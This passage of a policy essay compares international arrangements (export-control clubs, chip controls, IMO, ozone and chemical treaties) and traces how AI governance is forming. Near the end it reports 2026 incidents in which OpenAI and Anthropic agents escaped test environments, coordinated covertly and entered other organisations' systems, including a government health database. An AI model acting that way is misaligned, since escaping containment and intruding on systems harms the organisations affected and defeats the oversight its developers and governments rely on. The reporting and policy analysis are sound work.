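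For a smuggler or government looking for a supplier, only the lowest strictness in the row matters, unless the last two states have nothing to supply. The lowest is 0 for the club of three and 2 for the treaty among all five.

The last row combines both methods. It assumes that the two outsiders accept a weak general rule and that this rule does not make the club less attractive. Nuclear export rules combine the methods in a similar way. The Security Council's 2004 resolution requires every state to have export controls, and a smaller group of suppliers follows stricter rules.

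### Four export-control clubs

Four groups of countries, none of them based on a treaty, coordinate controls on exports that could help a buyer make weapons. The members agree on common guidelines and lists of sensitive goods, and each government decides for itself whether to license a particular sale.

| Club | What led to it | Founders | Members now | India | Russia | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
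| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's nuclear test, 1974 | 7 states (1975) | 48 states | Applied in 2016, not admitted | Founder, as the Soviet Union | Joined in 2004 |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological goods) | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | 15 states and the European Commission (1985) | 42 states and the EU | Joined in 2018 | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | The spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | 7 states (1987) | 35 states | Joined in 2016 | Joined in 1995 | Applied in 2004, not admitted |
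| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) | The end of the Western Cold War export club | 33 states (1996) | 42 states | Joined in 2017 | Founder | Outside |

The Australia Group began because buyers were going to suppliers in the countries with the weakest export controls. Iraq had made poison gas partly from ingredients it bought from Western companies. After a UN team confirmed chemical attacks in 1984, several governments restricted exports of these ingredients, but their lists differed, so Iraq could buy an item from a country that had left it off. Australia proposed a meeting to make the lists match.

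The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group included France as well as the states that most wanted strict rules. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but leaving out such a large supplier would have left an obvious gap in the arrangement. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, let members sell to a country that kept some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors. By 1992 the group had 27 members, and it made inspection of all the buyer's nuclear plants a condition for major sales. The rules became stricter while membership grew almost fourfold. Supporters of starting small would expect this, but the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 had also just shown the danger of the old rules.

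The Wassenaar Arrangement developed in the opposite direction. It replaced COCOM, a group of 17 Western-aligned states that had restricted exports to communist countries since 1949. Any COCOM member could block another's request to export a listed item. Wassenaar admitted Russia and several of its former allies and dropped this veto over individual sales. The larger group accepted a weaker rule, as the trade-off predicts, but its purpose had also changed. COCOM's members had a common enemy, while Wassenaar's agreed only to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and could disagree about which accumulations were destabilising.

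Even a strict club cannot control suppliers that remain outside it. North Korea, which did not belong to the missile regime, sold missiles and missile technology to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The regime could not stop these countries' missile programmes, but it made them slower and more expensive by closing off better suppliers.

### How consensus became a block

All four clubs decide by consensus, so any member can veto a new rule or a new member. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under heavy American pressure, exempted India from the condition it had adopted in 1992. India could then buy reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India applied to join the group in 2016. China insisted that members first agree on criteria for states outside the treaty, and Pakistan, which is also outside it, applied too. The members reached no agreement at their meeting in Seoul that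 June, and India's application remained undecided for years.

India joined the other three clubs between 2016 and 2018. China belongs to none of them, so it could not veto India's admission. This suggests that China's seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more relevant to nuclear exports than to missiles or chemicals. The consensus rule also lets each new member block later applicants. If India joined before Pakistan, it could keep Pakistan out permanently.

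After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement struggled to update its lists of controlled goods, and Western officials blamed Russia for blocking changes. The other members could neither outvote Russia nor expel it, so the United States, Britain, Japan and several European countries introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment instead. In 2024 the United States began to exempt countries with equivalent controls from some of its licence requirements, which gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls.

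Supermajority voting protects early strict rules in the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, and consensus protects them even better. But consensus also makes the rules hard to tighten, which matters more for a list of advanced electronics than for a list of nuclear equipment.

Leaving Russia out of Wassenaar in 1996 would have made the control lists easier to update, but it would also have left out one of the world's largest arms exporters. It might have been better to admit Russia but let a large majority of members change the lists, as ICAO does with its technical annexes. Governments may not have accepted majority decisions on controls over their own arms industries.

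### Controls on advanced chips

The most important recent export controls on advanced chips began outside all four clubs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips used to train AI systems and of the machines that make them. The United States controlled the leading chip designs, but Japanese and Dutch companies made some of the most important machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. Three governments could achieve a great deal because few countries could supply the equipment, much as a few suppliers could control fissile material in the 1970s.

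By 2026 these governments disagreed about how strict the controls should be. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American rules on chip-making tools (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It would also further restrict sales and servicing of older machines that ASML still supplies to Chinese customers. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November and considered its reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Congress was nonetheless adding the bill to the annual defence bill in early December (IO+, *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition*, 2026).

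In the five-state example, a state willing to accept 10 is now pressing a partner that prefers 8. The United States can use threats as well as benefits, because many foreign machines contain American technology and the United States claims legal authority over them. Threats may produce a stricter rule quickly, but a partner that was forced to comply has less reason to report violations or help with the next rule.

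Chinese companies had also found that they could get around controls on shipments by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on such customers.

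The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users. BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre in a country with weak controls can serve customers anywhere, so these countries resemble the lenient supplier that a determined buyer looks for. The United States closed part of the gap without asking them to join any arrangement. It can do this only while foreign data centres need chips covered by American rules.

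### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a much broader group around the AI supply chain, called Pax Silica. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories at the group's launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has endorsed the initiative but not signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

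Pax Silica grew quickly partly because it requires little of its signatories. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments say they intend to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and AI models, and to protect "sensitive technologies" from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration sets no common list of controlled goods and creates no duty to refuse a sale. The National (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said at a Pax Silica event in June that innovation, enterprise, investment and technological leadership were the surest way to broad prosperity. The group chiefly concerns supply and investment, so its 25 signatories shouldn't count as states with shared safety rules. It is also separate from the network of AI safety institutes, which deals with testing.

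This makes Pax Silica a poor example of starting small and strict. A few committed states began it, but they had no demanding rule for later members to accept. If they want one now, they will have to negotiate it among 25 signatories with different interests. They could avoid some of that difficulty by writing stricter agreements among a few members, but this would add another layer to the arrangement.

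Membership also does not guarantee easier access to American chips. The declaration's signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, yet the November chip rule added licence requirements for Singapore, a founding signatory, and for the United Arab Emirates, which signed later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for certain approved entities in the Emirates, but explains that advanced-chip designers based in Israel, another founding signatory, cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. The United States could make membership more valuable by tying access to shared controls, but it would then have to trust its partners to enforce them.

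The value of joining can also fall. On 3 December 2026, IO+ reported that ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other European companies had formed a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China, with plans for their own chip design centres and cloud services. These projects are at an early stage and may not produce a real alternative. If they do, American access will be worth less to European governments. In the five-state example, the fourth and fifth states would leave if the value of joining fell from 6 units to 3, even though the rule had not changed.

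## Can an arrangement built in pieces be made coherent?

By the time governments start to worry about fragmentation, they usually have several agreements they do not want to give up. They can still put these agreements under one standing body, write a parent treaty to which later agreements can be added, or merge the offices that run existing treaties. They can also draft the next agreement before a crisis creates demand for it.

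### One body for every shipwreck

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people on board, and roughly 1,500 died. Thirteen countries meeting in London in January 1914 adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and set up a patrol to look for icebergs. The First World War kept it from taking effect as planned. States rewrote it in 1929 and 1948, but they had no permanent organisation to look after it until the treaty creating the International Maritime Organization (IMO) took effect in 1958.

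The IMO was mainly a safety body until March 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England and spilled 120,000 tonnes of oil. Within two months the IMO held an extraordinary meeting on ship design and operation, as Marine Link recounts. Its members also set up a legal committee, which soon became permanent. By 1973 they had adopted two treaties on compensation, a third letting coastal states act against foreign ships that threatened them with oil, and MARPOL, a convention on pollution from ships. With MARPOL the standing body went beyond accidents to cover routine discharges such as the washing of oil tanks, which, according to the IMO, put more oil into the sea than accidents did.

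Ratification was much slower. MARPOL was still not in force when another series of tanker accidents occurred in 1976 and 1977. States then adopted a protocol that absorbed the convention, as IMO's *MARPOL* explains. The combined text took effect in 1983, 16 years after the *Torrey Canyon* spill.

The IMO had a similar problem with amendments. Under the early conventions, an amendment took effect only after a share of the members, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. Members adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object.

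Suppose a convention has 90 members, of which 40 accept an amendment, 10 object and 40 never reply. Under the old rule the amendment fails because it needs 60 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because blocking it would take 31 objections or enough objections from states with large fleets. A government's silence now counts in favour of a change instead of against it. Amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

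The faster procedure does not apply to new conventions. States adopted a convention on compensation for chemical spills in 1996, but it had not entered into force by 2009, according to IMO's *Liability and compensation*. The IMO also cannot enforce its rules. Enforcement is mainly the job of the state where a ship is registered, although a port can detain a clearly unsafe ship.

A standing body also does not stop its members from acting alone. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the United States began to require double hulls on tankers in its waters, and the IMO added a double-hull rule to MARPOL in 1992. When the *Erika* broke up off France in 1999, the European Commission proposed its own ban on single-hulled tankers. edie's *European Commission sets the stage for tighter control of oil tankers* reports that an IMO spokesperson objected to a "proliferation of national and regional regulations"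 and predicted that the old ships would go to Africa or Asia. The EU legislated anyway, and the IMO brought forward its worldwide phase-out deadline in 2001 and again in 2003. Large markets made the IMO act faster, but the IMO turned their separate rules into a common one, which reduced the danger that unsafe ships would move elsewhere.

Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Navigation equipment, port inspections and liability rules changed over the same decades, so it is uncertain how much the IMO contributed to the decline.

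### Assessing risks before an accident

Rules written after accidents can also address the wrong cause. Psaraftis (2002), in *Maritime Safety*, lists a series of disasters that led to new rules, including the 1994 sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, which killed 852 people. Governments mostly responded by requiring changes to ship design, although human failures were the main cause of most accidents. American investigators attributed the *Exxon Valdez* accident partly to a tired officer and an understaffed traffic service. Psaraftis accepts that a double hull may limit the damage from human error, but knew of no study comparing the costs and benefits that was done before governments required double hulls.

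The IMO responded with formal safety assessment, a procedure for studying risks before making a rule. Analysts list what might go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each accident is, propose ways to reduce the risk, compare costs and benefits, and make recommendations. The idea came partly from the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. In *Impact of the Formal Safety Assessment on Shipboard Operations*, Zec, Zorovic and Vranic trace the shipping version to a British report of 1992 and a British proposal to the IMO the following year. The IMO approved full guidelines in 2002. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* describes the earlier approach to regulation as "largely piecemeal and reactive".

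The procedure soon faced a difficult test with bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain and ore. Several assessments supported double sides for new bulk carriers, and in December 2002 the IMO's safety committee decided to make them compulsory. Greece, which has a very large merchant fleet, criticised the studies the next year, and the committee then dropped the requirement, as The Motorship's *Double side skin no longer mandated for bulk carriers* reports. IMO members had also noticed that assessments of the same subject gave inconsistent results. The Greek criticism may have been sound, and a costly rule should not rest on weak studies. But when an assessment is made before an accident, there are no recent victims to create pressure, so a government that dislikes its conclusion can delay action more easily.

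A standing body can accumulate knowledge from one crisis to the next, but someone has to maintain the records so that later regulators can find past studies. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), from an association of the societies that certify ships, warns that links to some of these studies may stop working after several years.

### When members do object

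Tacit acceptance can overcome inertia but not strong opposition. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for shipping, which combined a fuel standard with a charge on greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. They planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to MARPOL. The United States threatened supporting countries with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, and proposed that the amendment take effect only if enough states explicitly accepted it, as Bloomberg (2025) reported.

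The American proposal would have made a member's silence count as refusal instead of acceptance. It would also have disrupted the draft's timetable, which had fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from a shipowners' association, explains that some duties might have begun before the amendment was in force. Members never voted on the proposal. Instead, they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments in the same package.

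In December 2026 members again put off the decision. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that they agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate from April 2027 and which could take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned. The EU and Britain already have similar rules of their own, so European shipowners face stricter requirements than their competitors, a complaint German owners make in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. A shipowner may pay extra for clean fuel in one port and get no credit for it in the next. Tuvalu's transport minister spoke of "taking the fight elsewhere", possibly to the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Fragmentation can therefore return even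 under a strong central body if its members disagree strongly enough.

The dispute also endangered the procedure. BIMCO points out that the Net-Zero Framework went much further than the usual contents of MARPOL, and some states doubted that a pollution treaty should create a fund. If members had required explicit acceptance for the framework, opponents of later amendments could have asked for the same. Governments that use a technical procedure for a large political decision may make that procedure slower for ordinary safety rules.

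### Why the ozone protocol worked faster than the climate ones

A framework convention can provide coherence in a different way, because states negotiate the later protocols under one parent treaty. They have used this form for both the ozone layer and the climate, with very different results.

| | Ozone treaties | Climate treaties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework convention | Vienna Convention, 1985 | UN climate convention, 1992 |
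| Time from the convention's entry into force to the protocol's or later agreement's | About four months (Montreal Protocol) | 11 years (Kyoto Protocol), 22 years (Paris Agreement) |
| How states tighten existing limits | An adjustment that binds every member without ratification | Under Kyoto, an amendment that three-quarters of members must ratify; under Paris, each country sets its own target |
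| Trade with outsiders | Members must restrict trade in the controlled chemicals | No restrictions |
| Duties of developing countries | The same phase-outs some years later, with money for the extra cost | No emission limits under Kyoto; targets of their own choosing under Paris |

The Vienna Convention did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required richer members to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Members then tightened this limit by adjustment, a procedure for chemicals that the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the richer and most of the poorer members voting. The new limit normally binds all members six months after formal notice. In 1990 members agreed that richer countries would end production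 and use of the five CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, with small exceptions. Adding a new chemical is harder because states must ratify an amendment, as they did for hydrofluorocarbons.

The Kyoto Protocol had no such procedure. Its first emission limits ran out in 2012, and in December of that year members adopted an amendment setting new ones for 2013 to 2020. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

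The trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside the ozone protocol. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell to them. They also restricted imports of some products containing CFCs. Suppose a country exports refrigerators worth 100 units a year, split equally among ten other countries, and switching to another coolant would cost it 40 units a year. If three of its customers join the protocol and stop buying, it loses 30 units a year and is still better off outside. Once five have joined, it loses 50, so switching is cheaper. Each new member therefore gives the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join. Every UN member state eventually joined, although the fund for poorer countries also helped.

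Treaty design does not explain the whole difference between the ozone and climate arrangements. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and substitutes were within reach by the late 1980s. Fossil fuels powered almost every economy, so a similar trade restriction would have affected nearly everything countries sold to each other. States probably accepted adjustments by majority vote for CFCs because they expected the cost to be bearable. Both arrangements used a framework convention, so using one cannot by itself explain the speed of the ozone protocol. The biodiversity convention resembles the climate case, since its protocols took effect ten and 21 years after it did.

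### A wide treaty with some firm duties

To avoid these delays, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid framework convention on AI, which would cover most issues in general terms but include detailed duties and ways to check compliance wherever states already agree. They fear that without a common treaty, the United States and its allies might conclude one agreement on the safety of AI models, while China and many developing countries conclude another on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could include vague duties on both subjects.

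They warn that if duties are vague, governments may treat a minimum requirement as all they need to do, and the protocols may arrive too late for a fast-moving technology. Their convention would therefore list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. An existing or new body would immediately begin checking compliance with the firm duties, and the members' conference could develop a basic inspection system without waiting for a protocol. Access to markets or to some of the benefits of AI could depend on compliance, much as the ozone protocol used trade restrictions.

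The proposal's weakest part is its assumption that states already agree on something firm enough to write down. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and a growing view among governments and experts that some uses should be banned. They therefore suggest prohibiting, for instance, highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead or may be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. But governments can endorse trustworthy AI without agreeing on which systems to ban or who may inspect them. The list of firm duties might be short at first, though even a duty to report serious incidents would be useful.

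A deadline for a protocol also doesn't ensure that states will adopt one, because they can promise to negotiate but not to agree. Even the talks may start late, as with the review of plant patents. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a hybrid of this kind, with detailed rules on shipments and a promise to deal with liability later. States adopted the liability protocol in 1999, but more than 20 years later it still lacked the 20 ratifications it needed to enter into force. The difficult subjects in a hybrid may therefore stay unregulated for a long time, even when the rest of the treaty works. A hybrid is still better than waiting for agreement on everything, if its firm duties cover the worst hazards.

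### Three chemical treaties with one secretariat

States wrote the Basel Convention and two later chemical treaties separately, then placed all three under joint management. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lets countries decide whether to accept imports of listed hazardous chemicals. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The same pesticide can fall under all three treaties, as an import, a banned product and finally waste.

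In 2011 the three treaties got a single executive secretary, and since 2013 their conferences have met together every two years. Joint management is much easier than a merger because the treaties kept their own members, rules and legal duties, so states did not have to renegotiate or ratify anything. It works best when the problem is missing links between treaties, because the same staff can pass on information and prepare related decisions together. It can also save on meetings and administration, although a delegation of one or two people cannot follow several negotiations held at the same time.

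Some of the links predate the joint secretariat, since the Stockholm Convention itself requires its members to work with the Basel bodies on how to destroy waste that contains banned chemicals. Joint management makes such cooperation easier to organise, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the treaty text. Members reviewed the joint arrangement in 2013 and 2017 and kept it, which is good evidence that governments find it convenient but much weaker evidence that it has reduced pollution.

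The limits of sharing a secretariat are easier to see. Rotterdam members add chemicals to their list by consensus, and a few countries have blocked chrysotile asbestos, a known cause of cancer, since 2006. Stockholm members can use a three-quarters vote as a last resort, and in 2015 they listed the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection. The two conferences now meet in the same building in the same weeks, but Rotterdam still requires consensus. Sharing a secretariat also did not fill the gaps in membership, and the United States has signed all three treaties but ratified none.

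States have also continued to add parts, including a separate convention on mercury in 2013. In 2018 the members of that convention chose to keep its own secretariat, which shares some services with the other three conventions. For a subject they care about, governments may prefer an independent office to a tidy arrangement.

### Writing the treaty before the crisis

Preparation could prevent a new part from fitting badly. Wilkinson and colleagues, whose study of past crises found that existing institutions speed up a response, propose "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI. States would settle the scope, main duties and method of enforcement in advance, but leave the hardest questions about sovereignty and sharing costs until they were ready to adopt the text. Each agreement would consist of modules, so governments could choose those that suited the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce it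 where possible.

Wilkinson and colleagues use as their precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which grew out of a draft that was ready years earlier. The fit is imperfect, because no sudden disaster led states to adopt the amendment. Governments had proposed such amendments since 2009 and discussed them at the regular meetings of the ozone protocol until enough governments agreed. The case shows the value of having both a draft and a permanent forum for discussing it. The aviation body's draft on hijacking and the nuclear guidelines written after Three Mile Island are closer to what Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, since negotiators turned both into treaties within months of a crisis.

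The proposal also includes red lines, which are agreed descriptions of unacceptable risks that would trigger a prepared response. If someone used AI to help design a biological weapon, for example, governments might have to share information about the threat. At home, governments could define conditions that would automatically give officials temporary powers to demand data or restrict an AI system, subject to court review.

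A trigger's usefulness depends on the duties attached to it. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, under rules its members had accepted 15 years earlier. The declaration allowed it to issue recommendations, but governments could ignore them, and many waited weeks before acting. Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has been met, often using evidence held by the company or government responsible. A state that expects blame has a reason to dispute the facts, so an independent body should make that decision if governments will allow it.

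A prepared text may also be for the wrong crisis. Suppose governments can write complete agreements for three possible crises, which have a 20%, 15% and 10% chance of being the next one. If the right agreement would settle 90% of what governments need, the three texts would on average settle 45% × 90%, or about 40%. General modules, such as duties to report an accident and to admit investigators, might settle 40% in any crisis. The averages are almost equal, but the complete texts would be of no use in 55% of cases. They would settle more on average only if the chance that one of them fits the next crisis were above about 44%.

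A ready-made solution can also be worse than useless if it attracts support after a crisis it does not fit. For example, governments required double hulls after spills caused largely by human error. Dividing a solution into modules reduces this risk, but governments under pressure may still choose the most complete module over the most relevant one. A duty that depends on the harm, such as warning other countries about any AI incident likely to affect them, is less likely to miss an unforeseen crisis than one that depends on a particular weapon or type of system.

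The larger obstacle is agreeing on the draft. Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about binding AI rules, yet their first requirement is that states agree on the main duties and how to enforce them. They argue that governments can agree more easily when signing is still a long way off. That may be true of reporting and emergency contacts, but rivals who refuse inspections in a treaty will probably refuse them in a draft too. Some measures need no treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI.

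## How are international arrangements for AI being assembled?

Governments wrote most of their international texts on AI before any serious accident had happened. The launch of ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, prompted them to start in late 2022, and within a year the G7, the UN and the British government had each begun a separate process. Incidents began to drive diplomacy only in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into other organisations' systems.

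### From Bletchley to Shanghai

In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government offices that test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans, and several governments agreed to link their institutes in a network.

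The summits then shifted away from safety. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that Britain and the United States renamed their institutes, and that the Paris summit of 2025 replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. India, the host in 2026, emphasised sharing benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the change of emphasis in New Delhi, according to Flash's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. No treaty fixes the summits' agenda, so a host can drop a subject that another host considered urgent two summits earlier.

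Other governments and organisations were working at the same time. The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for AI developers that October. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a regular dialogue among governments and a scientific panel to summarise the evidence on AI, much as an existing panel does for climate change.

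In July 2025, China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, still classed it as a proposal in June 2026. It had a statement of purpose, but China had not specified who would pay for it or how members would vote.

| Step | Members | Duties | Enforcement |
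| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | The G7 | A voluntary code for developers | None |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A promise to cooperate on frontier risks | None |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start | Sharing of research and testing methods | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it, in Europe or outside | Binding duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Reports to a conference of the parties |
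| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | None | None |
| WAICO, proposed in 2025 | Open to any state | Undefined in June 2026 | Undefined in June 2026 |

The convention is the only treaty in the table, and frontier AI is not its main focus. It applies mainly to public authorities, lets each party choose how to address private companies, and exempts national security activities.

None of these steps followed an AI accident. The closest thing to a trigger was the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. Chesterman thinks it helped bring algorithms into mainstream debate about regulation. The division into separate forums therefore came before any accident had prompted action, as it did with plant genes and synthetic biology. Rich democracies went to the G7, European human rights lawyers to the Council of Europe in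 Strasbourg, and developing countries to the UN, because the members of those forums suited them.

### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of the company's test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When the General Assembly opened in September, the UN's scientific panel described the episode, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

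American developers other than OpenAI had incidents too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

The damage was small compared with that of Chernobyl or Bhopal, but the political attention was considerable. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. France, then presiding over the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

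### Four responses in ten weeks

Between 21 September and 30 November 2026, governments and companies announced four initiatives.

| Response | Members | Duties | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' call at the UN, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | None; requests to companies, governments and UN members | None |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, agreed in late September | Two states | Prompt warnings about serious incidents | None announced |
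| White House accord, 29 September | Six American companies and the US president | Four layers of controls and audits, all voluntary | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed on 30 November | Britain hopes for the G20 | Still to be negotiated | Still to be negotiated |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the leaders' call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

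News outlets counted the signatories differently. enikos.gr's *AI* reports 22 countries, The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) leaders of more than 20 countries, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) 22 leaders. The original text has 22 names but represents 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and one signatory is the president of the European Commission. This is the count at the launch, and the list was open to others.

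The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said it had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on, and wanted Europe and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). The delay is a serious objection to waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one to negotiating a treaty while enforcing current law.

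The second response came from the United States and China, which dominate AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. Both governments then published statements saying that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

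The channel was still being set up in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "establishing" it in a speech covered by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Neither government had said publicly who would answer an alert or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An investor interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash as well as a break-in.

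Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel at a Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. The published accounts show only that the two governments intended to hold the November dialogue, because the talks were still being planned on 17 November. Their military officials met in a separate working group on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, China suspended an earlier line in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two sides used it little even after they agreed to restore it in November 2023. A channel that either government can close in protest may be unavailable during the kind of crisis it is meant for.

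Only one government signed the White House accord, so it is not an international arrangement in the usual sense, but it matters abroad because its signatories include the leading American developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia. Each developer is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promise most clearly connected to the summer's incidents, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

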